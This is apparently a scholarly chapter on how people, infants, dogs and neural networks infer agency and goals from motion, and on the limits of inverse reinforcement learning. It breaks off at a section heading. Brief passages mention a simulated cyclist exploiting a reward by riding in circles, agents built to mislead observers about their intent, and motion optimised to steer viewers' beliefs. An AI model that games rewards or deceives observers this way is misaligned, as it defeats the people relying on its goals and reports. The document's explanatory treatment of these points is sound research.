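Apes and marmosets also treat some actions as directed at goals, but the actor in these studies was a person, another monkey or a robot that looked like one. In *Perception of animacy leads to expectation of goal-directed behaviour in dogs*, Gedai, Miklósi and Abdai (2026) used a remote-controlled car and a small rolling robot, neither of which looks like an animal. They divided 80 dogs equally into four groups. The first watched a person walk about, the second watched a machine come when a person called it, and the third watched a machine start by itself and change speed. The fourth, a control group, watched a machine move at a constant speed while screens hid its starts, stops and turns.

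The person or machine then approached the same one of two objects about ten times, always by the same route. After the experimenters swapped the objects, dogs looked more at the old goal before the actor turned towards either object. They also looked longer at that goal when the actor went to the other object than when it went to the goal.

All four groups, including the control group, behaved alike. Gedai and colleagues suggest that the control machine later came to seem animate because it started and turned by itself while approaching the objects. This is plausible, but then the experiment cannot show that animate motion caused the expectation. The dogs might also have learned to associate the actor with a particular object and looked there without attributing a goal.

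Other studies of dogs had different results. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues found that dogs expected a person, but not a box on a stick, to keep to the same object. Lonardo and colleagues found that dogs watching videos seemed to expect the actor to return to the same place, whether or not the actor was a person. None of the three studies tested whether dogs expect efficient routes, so the rationality principle has much better support in infants than in dogs.

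### Infants and neural networks

Most infant experiments test one expectation at a time, with different displays, so when infants fail a test, it is hard to tell whether they lack the expectation or the display confused them. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, put six tasks into one format, in which simple shapes move around a grid seen from above. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, then gave the tasks to 11-month-olds and three neural networks. In their main experiment, 58 infants took part and 47 to 49 completed each task.

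| What a surprised infant would be expecting | Did infants look longer when the agent broke it? |
|---|---|
| An agent seeks the same object after the objects swap places | Yes |
| An efficient agent stays efficient when the obstacles change | Yes |
| An inefficient agent becomes efficient when the obstacles change | No clear difference |
| A preference belongs to one agent and not to a new one | No clear difference |
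| An agent changes its goal only if it can't reach the old one | No clear difference |
| An agent fetches a key only when a barrier is in the way | No clear difference |

Woodward and Gergely would predict the two successes, and an earlier experiment with 26 infants had found both. The failures have several possible explanations. Infants had never handled the key and may not have understood what it did. In the task about preferences, the new agent appeared only in the outcome that infants were supposed to expect, so its novelty may have held their attention. An earlier study without this flaw found that infants do tie goals to particular agents, as they should if they think of a preference as something in the agent's mind.

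The networks learned from thousands of videos of similar agents behaving normally. Two predicted the agent's next movement and the third predicted the next frame, and the researchers measured surprise by the largest prediction error. None of the three predicted that the agent would follow the object when the objects swapped places, and one predicted that it would return to the old location. All three predicted that an efficient agent would remain efficient, even more strongly than infants did, but they made no such prediction for an agent that had taken needless detours.

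Stojnić and colleagues conclude that infants, unlike the networks, expect efficiency by default. The evidence is weak because infants who saw the inefficient agent did not look significantly longer at its later detours. The researchers rely instead on finding no significant difference between that task and the one with the efficient agent, but a real difference could easily have gone undetected in samples of this size.

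The overall comparison between the networks and the infants should also be interpreted with caution. The networks' scores differed from the infants' by 0.30 to 0.49, where 0 is a perfect match. A hypothetical viewer that was equally surprised by everything differed by only 0.14, because the infants showed no clear expectation in four of the six tasks.

These were small networks trained only on the benchmark's own videos. In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions*, Hein and Diepold found that a video transformer, a network that can relate any part of a video to any other, matched the infants more closely than these networks did but still made errors. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) applies a model that is closer to inverse planning and infers both the agent's goal and what kind of agent it is. But a model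 that solved all six tasks would have expectations that 11-month-olds did not show. A model that explains how infants understand agents would also have to fail where they do, for instance when an agent uses a key that the infant has never held.

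## Does seeing an agent come before finding its goal?

The experiment with dogs and moving machines was based on the assumption that motion first makes a thing look animate, and that the observer then expects it to have a goal. Most of the planning models leave out the first step. They treat the dot in the maze as an agent from the start, and participants were often told in the instructions that it was one. Outside the laboratory, an observer also has to work out which moving things are agents, and researchers disagree about how this relates to inferring an agent's goal.

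On the two-stage account, observers first detect that something is animate, which prompts them to look for its goal. On the one-stage account, seeing something as animate means seeing its motion as driven by mental states, so it never looks animate before it seems to have a mind. On the model-comparison account, observers compare two explanations of a path, that an agent produced it or that an inanimate object did. They infer the agent's goal while deciding whether there is an agent.

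### Agents first, minds second

Westfall defends a two-stage account. He argues that seeing an agent "turns on" social cognition by picking out the things worth understanding in terms of beliefs and desires. The observer then thinks about those things and attributes particular mental states to them. This fits the common experience of seeing someone and wondering what is on their mind. In another of Westfall's examples, a hiker comes upon a deer standing perfectly still and sees an agent, although the deer has made no movement that could reveal a goal.

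His main evidence is how quickly people detect animals. Kirchner and Thorpe showed people two photographs of natural scenes side by side and asked them to look as fast as they could towards the one containing an animal. Their eye movements already favoured the animal at about 120 milliseconds. In another experiment, people took 160 to 200 milliseconds on average to look at a diamond whose colour they knew in advance. These figures are not quite comparable, because the first is for the earliest reliable eye movements and the second is an average, but animals are clearly among the things people find fastest.

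Westfall thinks a process this fast probably works without the observer's general knowledge. Attributing a mental state usually requires such knowledge, because what someone intends by walking to a door depends on what is behind it and what the person knows about it. Detecting an agent may therefore be as close as vision can reliably get to detecting a mind.

The photographs show that people can detect an agent before they know its goal if it has animal features such as legs, eyes and fur. They do not show that this happens with plain shapes such as a cardboard disc, whose few movements are the only evidence of both agency and a goal.

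An experiment by Pratt and colleagues comes closer to answering this question. Four objects moved around a screen, bouncing off each other and the walls, until one changed direction without hitting anything. People then responded faster to a change in that object than to a change in the others. The turn seems to have drawn their attention even though the display contained nothing for the object to pursue. But Tremoulet and Feldman's viewers often said that a shape turning in an empty field was heading for something out of sight, so the people in Pratt's experiment may have seen a goal too.

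Westfall also cites evidence from autism. Congiu and colleagues found that autistic children were less likely than other children to use animate language when describing squares that crawled like an inchworm. Westfall takes such results to show a close connection between perceiving animacy and understanding minds. Yet the same study found that the autistic children had no difficulty perceiving social causality, in which one shape seems to react to another. If detecting animacy triggers social understanding, children who have trouble detecting animacy should also have trouble perceiving social causality, unless they can recognise the reaction in some other way.

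### Motion that already shows a mind

A dot that wanders at random looks barely animate, even though it shows two standard cues to animacy, self-propulsion and changes of direction. This is a serious objection to any two-stage account in which the first stage detects only self-propulsion. On the one-stage account, the dot looks lifeless because nothing seems to guide it.

The vision scientists Tao Gao and Ning Tang think that seeing an agent comes before finding its goal. They describe a ladder of agency, with rapid motion at the bottom and commitment at the top. Higher rungs require the observer to infer more about the mind behind the motion. A sudden dash suggests little about what a shape wants, but a shape that keeps pursuing one target while ignoring an easier one seems committed to it.

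The philosopher Grace Helton reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. She holds that if one feature is partly made up of another, and this relation is easy to grasp, then anyone who sees the first also sees the second. For example, someone who sees that a thing is azure also sees that it is blue. An action is partly made up of an intention, which distinguishes it from a mere bodily movement, so anyone who sees an action also sees an intention.

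Westfall replies that ease of grasping comes in degrees, whereas a person either sees something or doesn't, and that Helton's principle gives no clear threshold for seeing. He also distinguishes seeing a thing from seeing that something is the case. A person who looks at an empty driveway may see that the neighbours are out without seeing the neighbours. In the same way, a person might see an agent, and see that it intends something, without seeing its intention. This reply blocks Helton's argument but does not show that intentions are invisible, and Westfall allows that people may perceive them.

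Microscopic organisms are a harder case for the one-stage account because they can look animate to people who do not think of them as wanting anything. Part of the disagreement may be about the meaning of "animate". Parovel points out that the word covers impressions ranging from autonomous activity to fear, curiosity and aggressive intentions. People could detect autonomous activity without seeing a mind but still need to see one to perceive aggression.

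Some mental states also seem closer to perception than others. *Perceiving Animacy 'Right Now'* describes experiments in which people watched clips at normal or half speed while doing a visual search, then answered a surprise question. At half speed they were worse at choosing a verb for a social interaction, but no worse at working out which of three trucks an agent preferred. Slowing a clip does not change the agent's route, so it should not hurt judgments based on the route. The result counts against the idea that a single process infers every mental state. It also fits poorly with the idea of a first stage that contains no goals, because many verbs for social interactions, such as "chase", describe what someone is trying to do.

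### Comparing an agent with an object

The model-comparison account uses the same Bayesian reasoning as inverse planning, but adds the possibility that a moving dot has no goal. Suppose the dot makes five moves, each in one of eight directions. If it drifts at random, each move has a probability of 1/8, so any particular path has a probability of (1/8)⁵, or about 1 in 33,000.

Now suppose that an agent could have any of four goals, which the observer considers equally likely. One of them, goal A, predicts each of the dot's moves with a probability of 0.7. The other three predict each move with a probability of only 0.04. To find the probability of the path if the dot is an agent, the observer averages over the four goals:

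P(path|agent) = ¼ × 0.7⁵ + ¾ × 0.04⁵ ≈ 0.042

The path is about 1,400 times as probable for this agent as for a random drifter. Almost all of the 0.042 comes from goal A, so the calculation that reveals an agent also reveals its goal. An observer who first assumed that one moving dot in 100 was an agent would now be 93 per cent sure that this dot was one.

Suppose instead that the dot pursues A so indirectly that each move has a probability of 0.15 if the goal is A and 0.12 if it is one of the others. The evidence now favours an agent by only about 1.2 to 1, and the same observer would still put the chance that the dot is an agent at barely more than 1 per cent. This could explain why people fail to notice stalking, since the path gives almost no evidence that the pursuer is an agent.

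An observer who already knows that the dot is an agent can still learn something from the indirect path, because the probability of A rises from 0.25 to 0.50. The account therefore predicts that people who are told which disc is an agent could make a reasonable guess at its goal, even in displays where they would otherwise have seen no agent.

The result also depends on what the observer expects of objects. A puck on ice doesn't drift at random but keeps going the way it was going. Suppose a coasting object sets off in any of the eight directions and then keeps its direction with a probability of 0.9 at each move, with the other seven directions sharing the remaining 0.1. The three models then give these probabilities:

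| Path | Random drifter | Coasting object | Agent with four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to A | 0.00003 | 0.082 | 0.042 |
| To A around the corner of a wall, with one turn | 0.00003 | 0.0013 | 0.042 |
| A turn at every move, none of which any goal predicts | 0.00003 | 0.000000005 | 0.0000001 |

A straight path fits a coasting object about twice as well as it fits an agent. A turn around a wall favours an agent over a coasting object by 32 to 1. Aimless turning favours random drift over an agent by about 300 to 1, which would explain why randomly moving dots look barely animate.

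Gelman, Durgin and Kaufman argue in *Distinguishing between animates and inanimates* that a path alone is ambiguous even for adults, and that people see a moving object as inanimate when its path is consistent with Newton's laws and as animate when it is not. This rule is simpler than model comparison, but it wrongly predicts that the aimless dot will look highly animate, because a dot that keeps turning in empty space breaks those laws repeatedly. Unlike model comparison, the rule doesn't consider whether an agent would explain the path any better than an inanimate object would.

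### When the goal seems to move

In *Bayesian Model of Goal Direction Inference in Animacy Perception from Moving Dots*, Sato and Ueda (2025) tested the connection between goals and animacy by having people rate dots for animacy, intentionality and self-propulsion. They proposed that observers continually update a Bayesian estimate of the direction of a dot's goal, and that larger shifts in this estimate make the dot seem more intentional and more self-propelled.

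A dot's heading can change while its apparent goal stays the same. If the dot zigzags eastwards, alternating between north-east and south-east, its heading changes by 90 degrees at every turn, but its goal still seems to lie to the east. If it then starts zigzagging northwards, the direction of its apparent goal shifts by 90 degrees.

Sato and Ueda found that the size of shifts in the estimated goal direction significantly affected ratings of intentionality and self-propulsion, while the size of changes in heading had no direct effect on either. This can be consistent with Tremoulet and Feldman's finding that sharper turns look more animate. Their shapes turned only once, so a sharper turn also meant a larger shift in the apparent goal.

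The result is hard to reconcile with a first stage that detects self-propulsion before any search for goals begins, because the impression of self-propulsion depended on the estimated goal. But people may have revised their impressions before giving a rating, so the ratings cannot show which impression came first. The model also tracks only the direction of a goal and does not compare a model of an agent with a model of an object, so the experiment is better evidence that animacy depends on goals than that people make this comparison.

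*Mental inference*, by Burger and Jara-Ettinger, does compare models, but they are models of different minds. People know that a newborn baby, a pet and a wild animal have different mental capacities. The paper treats working out which capacities an agent has as Bayesian inference over models of how agents with different kinds of mind would produce behaviour. Participants watched short videos in the style of Heider and Simmel's film and, after a few seconds, could accurately infer what the agent's mind could represent.

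People could use the same reasoning to tell an agent from an object, by treating an object as something with no mental capacities. But the participants already knew they were judging an agent. The experiment therefore shows that people can tell kinds of mind apart by watching motion, but not whether they use the same reasoning to decide that something has a mind.

### Finding the right discs

Comparing explanations for everything on a screen would take a lot of work, since ten discs form 90 possible pairs of wolf and sheep. The 2019 model by Gao and colleagues avoids this with a fast search that covers all the discs in parallel and uses simple features to find movement that looks goal-directed. A slower process then selects some of the discs and infers their intentions with Bayes' rule. It can handle about four objects and two to three seconds of motion at a time, so it has only about 12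 pairs to compare, however many discs are on the screen.

Gao and colleagues compared the model with people's performance in several studies and found that a Bayesian observer with these limits could explain how well and how efficiently people detect chases. The model can also accommodate the finding in *Linking perceptual animacy to attention* that people take longer to find a chase when there are more discs. If the parallel search only suggests candidates, each extra disc is one more that it might wrongly suggest and the slower process would have to check.

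This model's two stages differ from the ones Westfall describes. Every disc in a chasing display moves by itself, so a first stage that detected only self-propulsion would pick out all of them without narrowing the search. To be useful, the first stage has to detect something about goals, even if only a disc's tendency to head towards another. The second stage then identifies which disc is chasing which.

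### A wolf on a leash

In the worked example, nothing explained the indirect pursuer's detours. Real detours often have a reason, as when a dog chasing a cat swerves because its owner is holding the leash. *Jointly Perceiving Physics and Mind* recreates this situation with three discs. One disc, the wolf, chases another, the sheep, while a leash ties the wolf to a third, the master, which can drag it away from the sheep. With the leash in place, indirect motion interfered much less with people's perception of the chase.

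Bayes' rule explains why. In the earlier example, goal A predicted each of the dot's five moves with a probability of 0.7. If the dot goes backwards on one of those moves instead, the odds in favour of an agent fall from about 1,400 to 1 to about 79 to 1, because an agent heading for A would do this with a probability of only 0.04. But if a tight leash pulled the dot back, a mindless object would have gone the same way, so the move is not evidence either way. After the other four moves, the odds are still about 246 to 1 in favour of an agent.

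This may also explain why lines between discs made chases so hard to detect in van Buren and colleagues' experiment. In *Perceiving animacy through schematic intuitive physics*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2024) suggest that such lines interfere because they are physically arbitrary, meaning that the discs don't move as if they were connected. In their displays, deviations and connections that made physical sense significantly increased perceived animacy, both when people freely described what they saw and when they searched for a chase.

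Tang and colleagues also compared two versions of the physics, a realistic Newtonian simulation and one based on force dynamics, a linguistic theory of how verbs describe causes. In this theory, one thing has a tendency of its own, such as the wolf's pull towards the sheep, and another opposes it. The force-dynamics version produced stronger impressions of animacy, and adjusting the Newtonian version's physical parameters did not remove the difference. If people do explain away a wolf's detours, they seem to use a rough idea of push and resistance to do so.

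The leash studies favour model comparison because the effect of a detour depends on what else could have caused it. The same backward movement should count against a chase when the leash is slack but not when it is tight. A two-stage theorist could add "not pulled by a leash" to the list of cues, as the cue-detection view can add contact with a paddle, but a list that covered every such case would amount to a theory of how forces and goals combine. A more plausible two-stage reply is that people first see an animate thing and then use the leash to work out its goal, but the free descriptions suggest that the leash also changed how animate the discs looked.

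### Separate regions of the brain

Brain imaging provides some evidence that detecting agents and finding goals are separate processes. Westfall points to the ventral temporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that helps to categorise what people see. Its responses distinguish pictures of people and animals from pictures of other things, including both plants and artefacts. This suggests that the visual system has a category for animate things, though the experiments used pictures of recognisable objects rather than moving shapes.

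Brain research on the perception of moving shapes has concentrated on the posterior superior temporal sulcus (pSTS), part of a long groove along the side of the brain. The pSTS responds strongly to animations like Heider and Simmel's, especially in the right hemisphere. Brain imaging with chasing displays suggests that it represents perceived intentions as well as animacy.

The pSTS can also respond when the motion shows no intention. In one experiment, people watched four circles and looked either for a chase or for two circles that mirrored each other's movements. On some trials all the circles moved at random, so the displays were equivalent in both tasks, but the pSTS was more active when people were looking for a chase. Its activity may therefore reflect an attempt to find an intention, which need not begin with detecting an animate thing.

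Researchers still disagree about what the pSTS responds to. Shultz, Lee and colleagues (2010), in *The posterior superior temporal sulcus is sensitive to the outcome of human…*, note a debate over whether it is sensitive to goals at all, and their own results suggest that it responds to how goal-directed actions turn out. *Perceiving Social Interactions* (2017) identifies a part of the region that responds strongly and selectively to interactions between two agents, and each agent's animacy or goals cannot easily explain this response. A chase always involves two agents, so the pSTS might be responding to the interaction rather than to the wolf's goal.

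Even a clear separation between brain regions would not show which process comes first. Functional brain imaging measures changes in blood flow that lag several seconds behind neural activity, whereas people can find an animal in a photograph in little more than a tenth of a second.

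## What motion cannot reveal about an agent's values

An observer who is sure that a moving thing is an agent may never learn what it values, however long they watch, because agents with different values sometimes behave in exactly the same way. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would be enough to determine it. For inverse planning, the question is whether an agent's behaviour determines its rewards, and with them its value function.

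### Going left 88 per cent of the time

Suppose an agent comes to the same fork thousands of times and goes left on 88 per cent of them. Under the softmax rule, its probability of going left depends only on β, which measures how reliably it picks the better option, multiplied by the difference in reward, d, between left and right:

P(left) = 1/(1 + e^(−βd))

This gives 0.88 whenever βd is 2, so at least three quite different agents fit the data perfectly.

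| Agent | Reward for left minus reward for right | β | Chance of going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 2 | 1 | 88% |
| Careful | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| Perverse | −2 | −1 | 88% |

The careless agent gains more from going left than the careful one does, but chooses less reliably. The perverse agent would gain from going right but reliably goes left, the worse option.

Confusing the careless agent with the careful one does little harm, because both prefer left. A second fork shows how strong the agent's preferences are relative to each other. If it goes left there 73 per cent of the time, βd is 1, so the difference in reward is half that at the first fork, provided β is the same at both. But the perverse agent has the opposite preferences. The usual softmax model excludes it by allowing only positive values of β, an assumption the observer makes before seeing any behaviour.

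### Rewards that leave behaviour unchanged

If every step has a reward of 0, every way of acting earns the same total and is therefore optimal. An observer who assumes only that the agent is optimal can explain any path by supposing that the agent wants nothing. The behaviour itself does not favour any one of the reward functions that fit it, so the observer needs another rule to choose among them. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell suggested preferring one that separates the observed behaviour as much as possible from worse alternatives. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes another of their heuristics, a penalty that favours rewards in only a few states.

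Mistakes make the agent easier to interpret in this case. If the rewards were all 0, the softmax rule would predict that the agent goes left half the time, so a rate of 88 per cent rules out rewards of 0. An agent that never made mistakes would always go left, which would show that left was at least as good as right but not how much better it was.

Another change to the rewards has no effect on behaviour even under the softmax rule. Give each state s a number, Φ(s), called its potential, and add the change in potential to the reward for each step from s to s′:

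R′ = R + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The additions cancel along a path, except for the potentials at its two ends. So every route from the same start to the same goal gains or loses the same amount, and the best route stays the best. This is called potential shaping, and it changes the value of each state from V(s) to V(s) − Φ(s).

In the earlier maze, the dot was four squares west of goal A and each step along the row had a reward of −1. The table shows how shaping with two different potentials changes the values of those squares.

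| | No shaping | Φ = V_A | Φ = 2V_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| Value 1 east | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Value 2 east | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Value 3 east | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Value at goal A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for a step east | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward for a step west | −1 | −2 | −3 |

Values rise towards the goal in the first column, stay flat in the second and fall in the third. In all three, going west from a square between the start and the goal is exactly 2 worse than going east, counting the rewards still to come, so an agent with any of these maps makes the same choices with the same probabilities. The observer can therefore learn how the actions available at a square compare, but not whether the agent's values rise towards its goal.

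Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, preserves the best policy. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, Φ assigns a number to each state, and γ is the discount factor, so a reward one step later counts only γ times as much. They also proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from changes such as multiplying them all by a positive number, could alter the best policy unless one assumes more about the environment. Without discounting, the proof that Klassen (2016) sets out in slides on the paper assumes that every way of acting eventually ends.

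Klassen also gives an example of a reward that is not a potential. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the reward each time round. With potential shaping, the cyclist would have lost as much reward riding away as it gained riding back.

Watching an agent learn may not reveal its values either. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives extra "shaping" rewards with one that receives only the original rewards but starts with different estimates of how good each action is. If those starting estimates match the potentials that define the shaping rewards, both learners make the same updates throughout, and their behaviour is indistinguishable under a broad class of rules for choosing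 actions. An observer could therefore mistake a learner's initial expectations for the rewards it received.

### What unlimited data would settle

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out exactly how much ambiguity about an agent's rewards remains when an observer knows its behaviour completely. If the agent follows the softmax rule, and the observer knows β, the discount and the effects of each action, two kinds of change to the rewards remain undetectable. One is potential shaping, and the other moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average.

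Several reward functions can fit the same behaviour, but this ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same, because they all rank policies in the same order. The exception is perfectly optimal behaviour, which generally reveals only which policies are best, not how the rest compare.

The ambiguity matters when the environment changes. Suppose a lever opens one of two rooms with equal probability. One agent gets a reward of 1 in either room, and a second gets 2 in the left room and 0 in the right. Both expect 1 on average, so if a button always gives 1.4, both prefer the button to the same degree. Then someone alters the lever so that it opens the left room 90 per cent of the time. The lever is still worth 1 to the first agent, but it is now worth 1.8 to the second, which therefore prefers it to the button. Nothing either agent did before the alteration could have revealed this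 difference.

Skalse and Abate proved that after even a slight change in the effects of actions, some pairs of reward functions that fit the old behaviour rank policies in opposite or nearly opposite orders in the new environment. The same is true of a change in how much the agent discounts future rewards, except in environments where actions make no difference to what happens next. Inverse planning must therefore restrict the possible goals in advance to predict what an agent will do in a rebuilt maze.

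### When the observer's model is wrong

Real observers do not know exactly how an agent chooses. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that the three standard models all in effect assume the agent is optimal, apart from some noise, and are therefore wrong in most situations. For example, people often care more about losses than gains, and discount the future in a way that these models don't represent.

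An observer who uses the softmax rule with the wrong positive β will still rank all policies correctly. To find only the best policy, the observer doesn't need the agent to follow the softmax rule, as long as the agent tries every action sometimes and chooses the best one most often. The perverse agent doesn't meet this condition, and neither does anyone who habitually chooses badly in some situations.

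An error about the discount can be much worse. Suppose an agent discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step, but the observer thinks the factor is 0.96. The agent is indifferent to a certain square. The observer could explain this by a reward of 960 for entering the square and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later, since 960 − 0.96 × 1,000 = 0. But at the true factor of 0.95, each visit would be worth 960 − 0.95 × 1,000 = 10, so an agent with those rewards would go out of its way to reach the square. Scaling up the reward and penalty together would increase the error without limit.

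The rewards in this example are bizarre, and the theorem it illustrates is about the worst case. A small error in the discount can lead to a very large error about rewards, but the theorem does not show that it usually does. Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in predicting the agent's policy can mislead badly, but they concede that this proof relies on reward functions very close to zero, which they consider unlikely. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong models of human choice can lead to large errors, but that better models reduce them.

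### Why simplicity isn't enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a preference for simpler explanations cannot rule out the perverse agent. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into actions and includes the agent's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from those rewards. An observer who makes no assumptions about the planner therefore cannot learn anything about the rewards from the behaviour.

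They then measure the complexity of each pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Three strange explanations turn out to be about as simple as any that fit:

- the agent has no rewards, and its planner always produces the observed behaviour;
- the agent gets a reward for doing exactly what it does, and its planner takes the largest immediate reward;
- the agent gets a penalty for doing exactly what it does, and its planner takes the largest immediate penalty.

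Each of these needs little more than a description of the behaviour. Any explanation that fits already contains such a description, because running its planner on its rewards produces the behaviour. Reversing the sign of both the rewards and the planner also adds very little to a program, so a sensible explanation and its perverse opposite are about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann were thinking of machines that infer what people want in order to provide it. A machine that used the perverse explanation would pursue what the person least wanted.

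These results depend on the programming language. In a contrived language, the sensible explanation could be a single character and all the others extremely long, so Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations like reversing a sign are short. They also conjecture that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is more complex than the strange ones. They argue that it would have to specify every bias precisely, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle questions people disagree on, such as which answer to a choice problem is rational.

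The conjecture is less plausible for a dot that takes shortest routes to A, since "it wants A and plans well" is a short description. But simplicity still favors the sensible explanation only slightly, because a program for one of the strange explanations can consist of the same description plus a few lines.

### How observers narrow the possibilities

Watching the same agent in different circumstances can reveal more about its values. In the lever example, an observer who watched the agents both before and after the alteration would learn which one cared about the room. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied agents that balance reward against keeping their choices varied, which also leads to softmax probabilities. They showed that the ambiguity shrinks if the observer sees behaviour for the same rewards under two different discount factors,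 or in environments that differ enough. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) gives a general framework for explaining why combining such evidence works.

This method works only if the rewards stay the same and the observer has the right model of planning. It cannot identify an agent that always acts against its own values, because that agent behaves just like a sensible agent with the opposite values in every environment.

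Here only an observer's prior beliefs can make the sensible explanation more probable. Suppose the observer thinks that one agent in 1,000 is perverse and the rest are like the careless agent. After 10,000 visits to the fork, they should still put the chance that the agent is perverse at one in 1,000, since both kinds of agent were equally likely to do everything the observer saw.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people routinely judge each other's preferences and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. Infants tend to treat the object someone reaches for, rather than its location, as the goal. This tendency may reflect such an assumption, but it concerns what agents want and does not rule out perverse agents.

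Baker and colleagues' maze models make much stronger assumptions: a short list of goals, known step costs and a positive β. These rule out potential shaping and perverse agents, but they don't make an agent's reward function identifiable in general.

Models of limited planners relax the assumption that agents plan well. Suppose an agent heading for A in a maze can plan only three steps ahead, and walks into a dead end every day because the dead end points towards A. An observer who expects good planning may conclude that the agent wants something in the dead end, while one who allows for short-sightedness can explain the detour without assuming another desire. If A moves to the other side of the maze, the two explanations predict different behaviour, because only an agent that wants something in the dead end should still go in.

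Armstrong and Mindermann describe how Evans and colleagues used Bayesian inference to identify preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. Chandra and colleagues mention that Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2020) extended inverse planning to agents that plan in a human-like way, not always optimally. Such models reduce the risk of mistaking an error for a desire. But each limitation the observer considers adds another possible explanation, so a model that allowed every kind of limitation would again be compatible with any reward function.

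### Motion designed to steer observers

Someone who knows what observers assume can use those assumptions to control what they infer. Chandra and colleagues used "inverse inverse planning" to animate a robot and a weaker character, a living cube of cheese, in a kitchen. In one animation, the robot pushes the cheese to a pink tile, apparently to help it, then keeps pushing until the cheese is trapped against a wall. The program had searched for motion that would make a simulated viewer see the robot as helpful during the first half and hostile during the second.

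The same movement can also look kind or unkind depending on the scene that precedes it. Chandra and colleagues took a single push that moves the cheese east, away from both tiles, and had the program design different opening scenes for it. In one, a table blocks the short route to the pink tile and the cheese is taking the long way round, so the push helps. In the other, the cheese is heading directly for the tile, so the push hinders it.

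An experiment tested how well this works on people by showing 98 participants animations from the program and from ordinary planning, in which the characters simply pursue their assigned goals.

| What the animation was meant to show | Viewers who saw it, designed motion | Viewers who saw it, ordinary planning |
|---|---|---|
| Robot helping | 73% | 6% |
| Robot hindering | 62% | 29% |
| Robot indifferent | 73% | 75% |

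Designed motion was about 12 times as effective for helping and twice as effective for hindering. Neither ratio matches the ninefold improvement reported in the paper's introduction. Designed motion made no significant difference for indifference, probably because the characters in the ordinary animations often did not interact.

In another experiment, Chandra and colleagues optimised the movements of a hopping lamp so that it seemed to struggle as it pulled a light box uphill. The 35 participants judged this box to be heavier than an identical one that the lamp pulled normally in 95.7 per cent of comparisons. They still judged it to be heavier in 68.6 per cent of comparisons with a box that weighed five times as much. Although the participants were judging weight rather than a goal, they made the same kind of inference, from visible effort to a hidden cause.

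Roboticists have used similar methods for other purposes. Chandra and colleagues cite work by Dragan on robots whose movements make their intent easy for people to predict, and by Pattanayak and colleagues on agents that deliberately mislead hostile observers about their own intent.

### Whether the inferred values are in the agent

Chandra and colleagues knew how they had made each kitchen animation, so we can check directly whether the value function that viewers inferred was in the agent. With ordinary planning, the helpful robot chose its actions using a value function that rose when the cheese did well, but only 6 per cent of viewers thought it was helping. In the designed animations, 73 per cent thought so, although the robot was not choosing its actions. The program selected them, and even decided whether the cheese's attempts to move succeeded, to increase a simulated viewer's belief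 that the robot was helpful. The program contained value functions for a helpful robot, but it used them to model the viewer.

Most agents are not performing for an observer, so someone who watches one in many different layouts can reasonably conclude that it tends to choose what leads to A. They would need evidence about the agent's internal workings to claim that it also contains the value function in their model. Even an agent that did compute values could use any of the three maps in the shaping table and take the same path to A.

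## From having a goal to having an intention

An observer who got past these difficulties and learned exactly what an agent values would still not know what it intends. Suppose a dot gets the same reward for reaching either of two restaurants, A and B, and loses 1 point for each step. The value of each square is the reward minus the distance to the nearer restaurant. On a square ten steps from both, A and B are equally good options, and the reward function doesn't specify whether the dot has chosen one of them.

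An MDP does not include such a record unless someone adds one. A reward maximiser's best next move depends only on the present state, which here is the dot's position. But a person who has decided on A differs from an undecided person on the same square, even if both have the same desires and the same distance to walk.

The maze models partly avoid the problem by giving the agent one goal at a time, which either stays fixed or changes at random. They don't explain why an agent that wants two things equally would settle on one of them.

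### Plans that settle a question

In Bratman's planning theory, an intention settles the question of what to do. Someone who wants both noodles and pizza can keep weighing the two. Once she decides on noodles, she stops weighing them, and her means–end reasoning has a new problem to solve, which is how to get to the noodle shop. The intention also excludes rival plans, because people can't rationally intend to do two things that they know they can't do together. She can't sensibly agree to meet a friend at the pizzeria at the same time, although she can still want to be there.

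Intentions of this kind are useful to an agent with limited time to think, because it doesn't have to deliberate again at every step. They also make the agent predictable to other people and to itself. Someone who has decided to spend August in Paris can plan a visit to the Louvre before choosing a flight.

In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque turned these ideas into a logic for artificial agents. An agent chooses a goal, then keeps it until it believes that it has achieved the goal, that the goal is impossible, or that the reason for pursuing it no longer applies. Meanwhile, it checks whether its actions have worked and tries again if they haven't. Finding a slightly better option is not one of these conditions, so such an agent can pass up an improvement that a reward maximiser would take.

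### The nephew and his uncle

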